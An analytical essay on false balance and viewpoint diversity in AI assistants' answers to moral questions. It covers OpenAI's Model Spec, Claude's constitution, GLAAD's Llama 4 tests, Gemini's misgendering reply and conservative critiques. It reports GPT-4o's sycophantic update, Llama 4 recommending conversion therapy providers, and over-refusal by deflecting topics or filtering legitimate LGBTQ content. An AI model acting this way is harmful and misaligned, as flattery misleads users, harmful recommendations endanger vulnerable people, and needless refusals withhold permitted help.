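# False balance and viewpoint diversity in how AI assistants handle moral questions

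## How AI assistants are told to handle moral questions

The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude publish documents describing how the assistants should answer questions. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" and "Is genocide justified?" as examples. Under this document, the assistant should generally respond to the euthanasia question by describing the laws, social norms and range of cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly state that genocide is wrong.

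A specification is a company's public account of how its AI models should behave. An assistant should give one answer as correct when a moral question is settled, such as whether genocide is wrong. If the question is open, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, it should set out several views without choosing one. Much of the public dispute about assistants and morality is over which questions are settled and which are open. Some critics complain of false balance, which means presenting views as comparably well supported when they are not. Others complain of too little viewpoint diversity, which means a fair hearing for the range of views that informed people hold on an open question.

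### OpenAI's sorting rule

OpenAI placed its rule under the heading "Assume an objective point of view" and distinguished factual questions, matters of personal preference and moral questions. It illustrated the rule with short examples and sample conversations, including these:

| Question or remark | Treatment OpenAI prescribed |
|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | Give the position with the strongest scientific support |
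| "I like anchovy ice cream, what do you think about that?" | Chat casually and respect the person's taste |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Give laws, norms and cultural perspectives, with no stance |
| Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? | Give the case for and the case against |
| Is it better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder? | Give the merits of each, without moralizing |
| Is genocide justified? Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that these are wrong |
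| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Say yes |

The class of settled moral questions is wider than the genocide example suggests. OpenAI first reserved plain moral answers for "fundamental human rights violations," but further down it extended them to any case with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective," where the assistant should avoid "false neutrality" and excessive qualifications. The question about tall people falls under the broader wording, because the answer is clearly yes without any appeal to human rights. But the broader wording also leaves more to judgment, because the passage doesn't explain how to decide which opposing perspectives are valid.

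It helps to classify each question separately, because an assistant that sorted by topic would have to treat open and settled questions alike. Under this rule, it is an open question whether a terminally ill adult may ask a doctor for a lethal injection. Whether a doctor may kill a patient who wants to live falls under the same topic, but it is about as settled as the question about slavery.

Under the rule for open questions, the assistant in effect withholds its own verdict without denying that there is a correct one. It should still discuss the question. OpenAI wrote that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda," and it marked as a violation a reply that deflects a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI approved two replies to a user who asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. In one, the assistant says it has no opinion and offers to present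 varying perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex and immediately gives the argument for affirmative action, that it levels the field for groups held back by past inequality, and the argument against, that favoring people by group identity is itself discrimination.

The rule was also only a default. Users and developers, the outside businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, could override it with explicit instructions. In one sample conversation, a developer has told the assistant to speak as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does so, although the person asking may not know about the instruction. In another, a user requests an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved reply gives one, starting with industrialization, and notes that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions. The sorting rule therefore matters most when someone asks a question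 without requesting a particular slant. OpenAI conceded that the assistant might then stay neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong or offensive, because its goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it."

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The wording above comes from the October 2025 text and may no longer be in force, because the release note (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026) mentions changes to some default behaviors without listing them. Mowshowitz (2026), comparing the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

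### Claude's constitution, and how such documents take effect

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its specification a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's specification sets rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. On contested moral questions, though, the two are similar. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to adopt by default a professional reticence about its own opinions on hot-button issues. This applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. The reticence does not excuse false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even when that is unwelcome. If a user asks directly for its view, Claude may say that it has one but would rather not share it, whereas OpenAI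 approves a reply in which the assistant says it has no opinions on affirmative action.

Anthropic also trains for even-handedness, which means treating opposing views with the same care, depth and willingness to help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the aim as "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" for opposing political viewpoints. An assistant could withhold its own opinion and still fail to be even-handed, for example by writing a polished essay for one side and three perfunctory sentences for the other.

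Developers use a specification to train the model, not to check each answer before the user sees it. They use it to produce example conversations and to judge the model's trial answers. Training on those examples and judgments adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely. Anthropic reports that it uses its constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses the constitution to help write training data.

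Models tend to follow their specifications but sometimes fail to. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to their makers' specifications, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, or flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of what its models will tell users.

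### Facts, values and questions that contain both

Both companies rely on a distinction between factual and moral claims. A factual claim is about how things are, and observation can count for or against it. A moral claim is about what people ought to do, or what is right, wrong, fair or cruel. The classic warning against confusing the two comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what "is" to statements about what "ought" to be without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that no moral conclusion follows from facts without a moral premise.

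Whether a question is moral or factual does not determine whether it is settled. "Genocide is wrong" is a moral claim that OpenAI treated as settled, so an assistant that gave both sides of every moral question would get it wrong. Many factual questions remain open among the people who study them, and an assistant that assumed they all had known answers would claim knowledge that nobody has.

Most real disputes mix factual and moral claims, as the tax question in the Model Spec does. Economists can gather evidence on how much revenue a higher rate on the wealthy would raise, how many wealthy people would move abroad, and how much investment would go with them. Whether people with a greater ability to pay owe a larger share is a moral question. Two people could accept every estimate an economist gives them and still disagree about the tax, because one cares more about equality and the other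 about keeping what one earns. They could also share a moral outlook and disagree because only one of them expects capital flight.

An assistant answering a question with both factual and moral parts has to report where the evidence points on the factual parts and lay out the competing values on the moral part. The sample answer that OpenAI approved does this only partly. It mentions revenue, fairness, discouraged investment and relocation abroad, but a reader cannot tell which of the economic predictions have good evidence behind them. This can create false balance, because the assistant gives factual claims the same even treatment as a real moral disagreement, and those claims may not deserve it. An assistant can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by reporting that a tax would raise revenue and writing as though this settled whether the tax is right.

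### Hallin's three spheres

Journalists sorted questions in much the same way long before chatbots existed. The American media scholar Daniel Hallin described the habit in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a book on press and television coverage of Vietnam, where he divided the journalist's world into three spheres.

The sphere of consensus contains values that journalists assume everyone shares. Reporters voice them freely and see no need to quote an opponent. The sphere of legitimate controversy surrounds it and contains elections, bills before Congress and other disputes that established political actors recognize as such. Reporters covering these disputes practice balance and keep their own opinions out. The sphere of deviance lies outside both and contains the people and views that mainstream society rejects as unworthy of a hearing. Journalists ignore these views, or expose and condemn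 them.

The three spheres match the Model Spec's categories closely but not exactly. Open questions correspond to legitimate controversy, while a settled question covers both consensus ("slavery is wrong") and deviance ("slavery should be legal"). Editors can also keep a deviant view out of the newspaper by not covering it. An assistant has less choice because the user raises the view and wants a response. Under OpenAI's rules, a user could even request the best case for Stalin.

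Hallin was describing what reporters did, not recommending it, and his history is a reason not to treat the current boundaries of debate as a guide to moral truth. Early in the Vietnam War, American journalists largely treated the purposes of American policy there as common ground. On Hallin's account, serious doubt entered ordinary coverage mainly because politicians and officials in Washington began to disagree about the war. Other people had been making moral arguments against it for years, but reporters had treated those people as outside the debate. A company that sorts moral questions by what respectable opinion currently disputes would have the same weakness.

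### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can treat a settled moral question as open, for example by listing considerations on each side when somebody asks whether slavery should be legal. It can also give one camp's answer to a contested question, such as euthanasia, as though everyone agreed on it.

Progressive critics mostly fear the first error. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec to allow neutrality on topics that some people find offensive, The A.V. Club objected in *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations* that ChatGPT would answer a question about the Black Lives Matter movement by asserting both that Black lives matter and that "all lives matter," a phrase that many people use as a retort to the movement. The article treats the change as a removal of safeguards and calls any rollback of "humanistic protections" a political stance in its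 own right. This short, hostile news item offers no evidence that such answers change what anybody believes, but it does illustrate the critics' objection that a balanced format can seem to lend respectability to a view that has not earned it.

Conservative critics mostly fear the second error. They complain that assistants present progressive positions on subjects such as abortion, gender and race as if no informed person disagreed. OpenAI evidently saw a similar risk, because it wrote sample violations that conservatives would recognize. In one, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the assistant responds with a short lecture on marginalized communities and social justice. OpenAI faulted the reply for implying that there is a correct way to celebrate and for its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism." OpenAI invented the example, so it cannot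 show how often real models do this.

Treating a settled question as open is the error progressives usually complain of, but conservatives can object to it too. In another example in the Model Spec, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person (refer to them as the wrong gender) to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI's approved answer is "Yes," and it marked as a violation a reply that calls the matter complex and sees no easy answer. A conservative would probably be the first to object to that reply. Both sides want plain answers to questions they consider settled, and a fair hearing for their own views when they think those views might be excluded.

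A company can reduce complaints of false balance by having its assistant treat fewer moral questions as open, but then more people will find that the assistant has taken a side against them on something they regard as a matter of conscience. Treating more questions as open has the opposite effect. Sorting the questions better could reduce both errors, but the company would need some view of which moral claims are beyond reasonable dispute, and philosophical critics of neutrality point out that this is itself a moral view.

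## The progressive case: balance can lend standing to harmful views

Progressive critics make four arguments against balanced answers. The first is that such answers misstate the evidence when a moral dispute rests on a factual one. The second is that they treat a group's equal standing as debatable. The third is that declining to judge favors whichever view is already dominant. The fourth is that an assistant answers vulnerable people privately, on a scale no newspaper has. A reader could accept any of these arguments and reject the others. Much of the criticism dates from April 2025, when Meta released its AI model Llama 4.

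### Llama 4 and conversion therapy

Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed the kinds of training text available on the internet. It wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and to respond to different viewpoints "without passing judgment." Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often. These figures don't measure whether an answer reports the evidence correctly, so a model could do well on both and still describe a discredited treatment as one option among several.

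GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organization, saw the announcement as a warning sign and tested the model that month. Jenni Olson, who directs its social media safety program, described the tests in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. Her team asked the model for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction," a phrase that promoters of conversion therapy use and people struggling with their sexuality pick up. Conversion therapy is the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, and the major American medical organizations reject it.

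Olson considered the first answer good. It described conversion therapy as harmful and listed resources such as the Trevor Project, a crisis service for young LGBTQ people. The second and third prompts produced worse answers. One passage read, "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025) reported that the model also recommended several providers. Gay Express's *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends 'Conversion Therapy'* (2025) quoted the model's caveat that many professionals criticize the approach "due to potential harm."

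The findings first appeared on April 21 in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), where a GLAAD spokesperson said that this kind of both-sidesism "legitimizes harmful falsehoods." None of these three outlets quoted a reply from Meta to the tests. Earlier, when a reporter for 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* (2025) asked about the company's new aim, Meta referred him to its announcement and to two studies that found language models often land on the left-libertarian part of a political map. Those studies address whether models lean left, but not how Meta decides which issues have two sides worth presenting. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted the company to write out how it makes that decision. She also asked who Meta thinks is harmed, and how, when a chatbot fails to give both sides.

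GLAAD returned to the episode in June 2026 in *Build for Everyone*, a set of recommendations for AI companies. GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, wrote in the opening letter, "Neutrality is no longer an option." In the case study on Llama 4, GLAAD includes a screenshot of a reply and says that Meta's own policies prohibit content promoting conversion therapy, so the company's AI was producing material that its users were not supposed to post.

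This evidence is thin. GLAAD mentioned "a series of tests" but did not publish the number of prompts or how often the bad answer came up; Olson's account mentions three prompts. She described tests of Llama 4 only, and without a comparison to Llama 3.3, nobody can tell whether Meta's new aim caused the answer. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, since a phrase that promoters favor could steer a model toward text they wrote. It is also unclear whether later models behave the same way. "We don't know if it still is," Olson said of Meta's AI in July 2026, blaming the company's lack of transparency.

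The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, has attacked the sourcing of GLAAD's report, objecting that a violent remark attributed to the companion app Replika came from a study that relied on anonymous Reddit posts. The complaint is fair for the Replika example, but it does not apply to the Llama 4 case, where GLAAD ran the tests itself.

### Misstating the evidence

The complaint about evidence does not depend on any view about sexual morality. Whether therapy can change a person's orientation and how the attempt affects patients are factual questions. Someone who believes on religious grounds that gay sex is wrong still has reason to want correct answers, particularly if he is thinking of paying for the treatment.

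Each statement in Llama 4's reply may be true. Some people do explore conversion therapy, and many professionals do criticize it. Together, though, the statements give the impression that the profession is split, when according to GLAAD every major American medical and mental health organization has condemned the practice. The caveat does little to correct this impression, because "many professionals" is how one would describe one side of an ongoing dispute.

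Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, told 404 Media that it was dangerous to treat scientific questions about health or climate as matters of left and right. She compared Meta's approach to putting an anti-vaccine conspiracy theorist on a par with a doctor. *Meta's Right Turn* (2025), an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, links the approach to what it describes as news organizations' old habit of giving debunked claims equal footing with established facts. The essay also predicts that Llama will come to treat climate denial as valid as climate science, but it cites no output in which the model did so. The conversion therapy replies remain the critics' main example.

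Meta and its critics are partly talking about different things. Meta set out to correct a political lean, and conversion therapy is politically contentious in the United States. GLAAD answers that following medical consensus is a matter of basic accuracy, not political bias. The public can be divided on a topic even when the evidence points firmly one way, so a company that chooses which topics to balance by how much people argue about them will sometimes present one-sided evidence as evenly split.

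This argument is the easiest of the four for a conservative to accept, but it also applies to the fewest cases. When professional bodies condemn a treatment, they are usually both reporting findings and making an ethical judgment, and the evidence directly supports only the findings. Agreement on the facts would not end the disputes over same-sex marriage or abortion, so a critic who wants the assistant to take a side on those issues needs a different argument.

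### Equal standing as a matter for debate

Suppose a gay man asks an assistant whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry, and it accurately presents the best case for and the best case against. Many progressives would still object that the answer treats his claim to the same legal rights as his straight neighbors as open to reasonable disagreement, when nobody presents two sides on whether those neighbors should be allowed to marry. GLAAD similarly warns of training data that wrongly presents LGBTQ lives as "fringe" or issues of equal rights as "controversial."

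On this view, it is wrong to open the question at all, however carefully both sides are stated. OpenAI's example about tall people and sports shows the view's appeal, since a tall reader would find a balanced answer bizarre and perhaps insulting. When people ask GLAAD to show real-world harms, Olson answers that being "constantly under attack for who you are" is one.

The obvious objection is that calling a view harmful assumes the answer to the question in dispute. An opponent of same-sex marriage will usually deny that he is questioning anyone's equal standing and say that he is arguing about what marriage is. If a company excludes his view for denying equality, it has already decided that he is wrong. Opponents of abortion can also use the progressive argument against balance. They believe that a fetus has the same moral standing as anyone else, so to them a balanced answer on abortion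 treats that standing as debatable. A progressive who rejects this use of the argument has to explain why a fetus lacks the standing that a gay man has, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

The critics can best reply by first admitting that they are asking the company to act on their moral view. OpenAI told its assistant to call slavery wrong without requiring that everyone agree. A company that classes same-sex marriage as an open question has also made a judgment, that the case against it is reasonable enough to deserve a hearing, and should have to defend that judgment too. The critics can also argue against recommending conversion therapy without first winning the argument about homosexuality, because almost everyone counts injury to a patient as harm, whatever their moral outlook.

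I think this reply is good as far as it goes, but it only puts the company and its critics on the same footing.

The company still has to decide whether a particular question belongs with slavery or with euthanasia. It cannot do so by checking whether the question is controversial, because the answer depends on whom it asks. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) gives the example of same-sex marriage, which American Democrats tend to find uncontroversially good and Republicans may find more contentious.

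### Whether declining to judge favors the dominant view

Some moral views already have the support of law, custom and many people. An assistant that declines to judge leaves those advantages in place. If the dominant view is unjust, the people it disadvantages continue to be harmed.

Dominance also affects which questions get balanced treatment. An assistant gives arguments on both sides when a user asks whether it is wrong to eat animals, but simply provides a recipe when a user asks how to roast a chicken. It presents the objection to eating animals as one position among several, but never presents the common practice that way when someone is just following it.

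Rystrøm made the argument from dominance in an audit of Delphi, an experimental model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained on moral judgments from crowd workers. He took questions on social issues from ISideWith, an American website that matches users to political parties, and turned them into statements for Delphi to judge. He measured how contested each question was by multiplying the share of users who said yes by the share who said no, then by four. An even split scores 1, and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36.

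A well-calibrated model would be less certain about the more contested statements, but Delphi was confident about most of them, however divided the public was. Rystrøm then compared Delphi's answers with those of each party's supporters, scoring agreement as 1 minus the gap between the share of a group that said yes and the share that Delphi's output implied. Agreement with Democrats was 0.11 higher than with the site's users as a whole, and agreement with Republicans was 0.14 lower.

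Rystrøm thought that training on a large pool of judgments amplifies the majority's positions and drowns out small groups. He wrote that "often, having no stance is also a stance," and thought that a company gives the majority still more authority when it markets the resulting system as "neutral" or "objective."

The audit offers only limited support for this. Delphi issued moral verdicts, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant withholds them. The views it amplified were closest to those of the Democrats and the Peace and Freedom Party, a small left-wing party, whereas progressives usually have other views in mind when they speak of dominance. Rystrøm suggested that the young, female makeup of the crowd workers may explain the skew. A conservative could cite the same figures as evidence that progressive views dominate AI training. Rystrøm also acknowledged that Delphi was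 never widely deployed and that ISideWith's users are probably unrepresentative of Americans, which makes it hard to separate a skew in Delphi from a skew in the website.

An assistant's verdicts could also entrench the dominant view more than its silence would. Birhane argued that text from the internet reflects the people who have access to it, mostly in Western societies whose views "often adhere to the status quo." If she is right, a model trained on that text may well side with the status quo in its verdicts. The argument from dominance is a good reason to doubt that reticence has no effects, but it favors giving verdicts only if they are likely to be better than the views people already hold.

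### Private answers to vulnerable people

When a newspaper gives a crank as much space as a scientist, rival papers can criticize the article, experts can write in, and the editor can print a correction. An assistant's answer normally reaches one person, so others are less likely to notice false balance in it. GLAAD learned what Llama 4 would tell a user about conversion therapy only because it checked.

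Someone who receives such an answer may also find it hard to judge. GLAAD writes that phrases such as "unwanted same-sex attraction" are among the most common queries from LGBTQ people struggling with their identity. It also describes a parent trying to understand a child who has just come out. A teenager who has told nobody that he is gay cannot easily ask a friend or a teacher whether the chatbot was right.

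This problem is worse when a model is widely used. Meta used Llama 4 to run the assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and also let outside developers download the model and build on it. GLAAD points out that a handful of models from companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic power thousands of other apps, so a flaw in one model can appear in products whose makers never noticed it.

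In GLAAD's tests, Llama 4 answered well at first but badly on the follow-ups. A company that checked only first answers would have passed the model, even though users who keep asking after a warning may be the ones who most need it repeated.

Privacy and scale make a bad answer more damaging, whether the mistake is a wrong verdict or misplaced balance, but they do not help us decide which answers are bad. GLAAD's tests recorded only what the model wrote, so they do not show how it affected readers' beliefs or behavior. Experiments are needed to find out whether the balanced format itself makes a view more acceptable.

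LGBTQ users seem to want better answers from AI rather than fewer. In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group LGBT Tech, which GLAAD cites, 73 percent of LGBTQ adults in the United States were concerned about misinformation from AI, and the same share thought AI could improve access to information.

### Airing a view and weighing it

Critics of balance sometimes want the assistant to leave a view out entirely, and sometimes only want it to say which view is better supported. Llama 4's first answer to GLAAD met the weaker demand by bringing up conversion therapy and saying that it was harmful, which Olson counted as a good result. The later answers did not meet this demand. They also recommended providers, which an assistant doesn't need to do to explain what supporters of conversion therapy believe.

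The demand for silence has drawbacks that the weaker demand avoids. A teenager whose parents have already booked conversion therapy needs to know what it is, what its promoters claim, and what is wrong with those claims. Some critics of Meta still value refusals. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of building a usable model and that he could not see why Meta would advertise having fewer. But GLAAD complains in its own report that safety filters have disproportionately removed legitimate LGBTQ content, so a rule of silence on sensitive subjects could do the most harm to the people it is supposed to protect.

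On factual matters, the weaker demand adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic already promise in their specifications. Moral questions are harder because there is no agreed measure of support for a moral view comparable to clinical evidence about a treatment. An assistant that told a user the case for same-sex marriage was better supported than the case against it would be abandoning reticence and giving its own verdict. Critics who argue from equal standing want assistants to give that verdict.

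## The conservative case: assistants treat left-leaning moral views as settled

Conservative critics think assistants already treat moral questions as settled too often, usually in favor of progressive answers, while progressive critics want them to treat more questions as settled. The conservative critics argue that this bias is easy to miss because it shows more in word choice and safety rules than in open declarations.

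### Misgendering someone to stop a nuclear war

In February 2024 a user on X asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a trans woman, to stop a nuclear war. *Google AI*, an indignant article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes the reply, which began "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse" and then called the question complex. Elon Musk, whose company xAI made the rival chatbot Grok, found the reply "extremely alarming." Thalen reported in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner* that Grok gave the same answer.

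Google was already apologizing for Gemini images that showed some German soldiers from the Second World War as Black or Asian. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias," according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database.

According to a news report carried by techyes, OpenAI had the Gemini query in mind when it revised its *Model Spec* a year later. The February 2025 version contains the example in which the approved answer is "Yes." OpenAI marked both a flat "No" and a reply that calls the question "a complex one," which is close to Gemini's phrasing, as violations.

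The example embarrassed Google because nearly everyone agrees about the answer, including people who think misgendering is cruel. Gemini replied as though no number of deaths could outweigh the norm against misgendering. We learn little from that reply, or from OpenAI's "Yes," about ordinary cases, such as whether a teacher should use the pronouns a student asks for. The question itself uses the word "misgender," which implies that a person's own account of their gender is correct. A conservative who believes that sex determines the right pronoun would say that using that pronoun isn't wrong in the first place.

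### Who decides what is settled

Musk's explanation, quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024), was that "AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators." The jibe has a serious argument behind it. Somebody at the company has to decide which moral questions are settled, and people easily treat a question as settled when nobody they know disputes the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, where about four in five voters chose Kamala Harris in 2024. Staff who live and work there could mistake a view that half the country rejects for common ground.

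The February Model Spec leaves room for this mistake. OpenAI told the assistant to allocate attention to views in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support," a version of the rule of due weight. The passage doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Polls of philosophy professors and weekly churchgoers would show very different levels of acceptance for views on abortion.

Conservatives make the same complaint about the text that models learn from. The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding* argues that elite universities, major newspapers and big foundations lean left, and that AI does too because it relies on the past. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) reports a "concerning misalignment of values between ChatGPT and the average American," though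 this gap could come from the staff, the training text or both.

Grok's answer about Jenner suggests that the lean comes from the training text. Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, so the politics of xAI's leadership can hardly explain the answer. If the lean comes from text that every developer uses, hiring more conservatives would not remove it. A company would have to correct for it deliberately, as Meta said it was trying to do with Llama 4.

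An unrepresentative group can still be right, as American abolitionists were during the decades when they were a small minority. But a company can't use that defense if it calls a question settled on the grounds that everyone agrees.

### How chatbots rate think tanks

OpenAI also told the assistant to describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources," so it matters which sources a model considers reliable. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington, tested this in August 2025. Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025), in *AI Models Rate 'Right' Think Tanks Lower*, asked five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, to rate 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria. These are the average scores out of 5:

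| Measure | Center-left think tanks | Right-leaning think tanks |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 criteria | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Moral integrity | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Objectivity | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Research quality | 4.4 | 3.0 |

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, said that the chatbots had a new target to "smear" and that all of them favored "leftist" think tanks. The scores don't quite support this, because the models rated center-left think tanks highest, while left-wing and center-right think tanks tied at 3.4, according to the key findings of *AI Models Rate 'Right' Think Tanks Lower*.

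Daniel Shaviro, a tax law professor at New York University, wrote in a one-sentence blog post that the AEI researchers "failed to apply Occam's Razor" (Shaviro, 2025, *Sometimes, it's right on front of your eyes*). He presumably meant that right-leaning think tanks score worse because their work is worse. He offered no evidence, but the published findings don't rule out his explanation because they include no independent measure of quality. The researchers observed that models from different companies gave similar ratings and concluded that the bias originates in underlying model behavior, but the models might also agree because they had all picked up the same real difference in quality.

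The moral integrity scores are harder to defend as accurate. No evidence could show that one policy institute has 3.8 points of moral integrity and another 2.8. Such a score is a moral judgment about a political organization, although the researchers had asked the model for one.

AEI's larger worry is that writers, committees and donors will rely on these ratings when choosing whom to cite or fund, which would entrench the original bias. That could happen, but the findings cover only what the models wrote, so they don't show how anyone used it.

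### Words that take a side

In the abortion debate, "unborn child" presupposes that abortion kills a child, while "fetus" lets a speaker avoid saying whether it does. Terms about gender also carry assumptions. "Sex assigned at birth" suggests that a doctor made a decision, while "biological sex" suggests that the doctor observed a fact. "Gender-affirming care" names a treatment after a benefit that its critics deny, and "child mutilation," a phrase some opponents use, names it after a harm that its supporters deny.

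Conservatives complain that assistants use progressive terms by default, such as "fetus" and "gender-affirming care." An answer that does this could favor one side's description of the facts even if it gives both sides the same number of sentences. Defenders can reply that these are the usual terms in American medicine. The critics see that as part of the problem, because they think the professions took a side when they adopted the vocabulary.

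In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) looked for political preferences in the text models write, because forcing them to pick answers on a political quiz does not resemble normal use. Models were more likely to use terms typical of Democratic members of Congress than terms typical of Republicans. Rozado was cautious about the cause because it is hard to establish a baseline of everyday language. Congressional vocabulary also covers far more than moral disputes, so the result doesn't measure how often an assistant's wording tilts an answer on abortion or gender.

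An assistant can report each side's argument in that side's own terms, but when it speaks in its own voice, it still has to choose a word for the subject in dispute. On abortion, no common word satisfies everyone.

### Harm, fairness and the values left out

*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that liberals based their moral judgments mainly on preventing harm and on fairness. Conservatives drew more evenly on those two concerns and three others: loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, or the sense that some things are sacred and others degrading.

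Conservatives can use this finding to argue that an assistant may be biased without favoring any party. Suppose it explains that euthanasia relieves suffering and respects the patient's choice, then adds that some religious people believe life is sacred. It has presented the first two considerations as reasons and the last as a fact about what some people believe, so a reader would think that only supporters of euthanasia have arguments.

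OpenAI's own February Model Spec contains a strong example for the conservative case. A user asks whether it is okay that he likes to read hardcore erotica with his wife. The approved reply calls this "perfectly okay" and adds that "there's nothing wrong with it" as long as it is consensual and they both enjoy it. OpenAI marked another reply, which advised him to consider how such interests fit his values, as a violation and called it "judgmental." Many Christians, Muslims and Jews believe that pornography degrades a marriage even when both spouses enjoy it. OpenAI's own rule is that the assistant should not give a verdict on a question with a valid opposing perspective, so the approved reply implies either that this perspective is not valid or that nobody considered it.

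Even where OpenAI protected a conservative value, it did so in liberal terms. The approved reply about Independence Day is warm about the holiday but describes how the user celebrates it as "deeply personal." Someone who thinks citizens owe their country gratitude would not describe the celebration as a matter of personal choice.

Still, harm and fairness may be the best common ground available, since conservatives care about them too. An argument from suffering can persuade almost anyone, without the shared belief that an argument from sanctity requires. Many conservatives would also gladly accept OpenAI's fairness rule, under which the assistant must give the same proof the same grade whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Critics reply that this common ground includes nearly everything that matters to liberals but leaves out much of what matters to conservatives. They can accept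 harm and fairness as a starting point for argument and still object when an assistant decides a moral question on those grounds alone.

### Safety rules that carry moral verdicts

OpenAI's February rule on settled moral questions cross-references its ban on hateful content aimed at protected groups. Hardly anyone objects to this connection when the question is slavery or genocide, but it is contentious for statements that some people consider hateful and others consider a moral or religious belief, such as that a trans woman is a man or that gay sex is a sin. If a policy team classes such a statement as hateful, the assistant may refuse to write a defense of it without the company ever having to list the moral question as settled.

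Twitter banned the targeted misgendering of transgender users in 2018 and dropped the explicit ban in 2023, after Musk bought the company. Such posts presumably affected the people they targeted the same way in 2023 as in 2018.

This argument would hold even if every incident reported by LGBTQ advocates were genuine, so it goes further than the Daily Caller News Foundation's response to GLAAD's 2026 report, which attacked the report's sourcing. The argument is limited, however, because any rule against hateful content requires a judgment about what is hateful, and having no rule wouldn't avoid moral judgment either. A company could ban threats, slurs and abuse of individuals while allowing people to state and defend the underlying beliefs. Many conservatives would accept that distinction, but a progressive who thinks the beliefs themselves deny someone's equal standing would not.

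### The 2025 executive order

President Trump turned several of these complaints into purchasing policy on July 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

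Trump called DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies distorting AI. He wrote that in AI it includes incorporating concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism," unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality (the idea that disadvantages based on traits such as race and sex compound one another). As evidence, he cited the misgendering answer and a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for images of them.

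The order is less restrictive than its title suggests. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the openness requirement by disclosing its specification, among other documents, so publishing something like the Model Spec counts in a company's favor even if the document contains moral verdicts. A vendor that breaks the contract's terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

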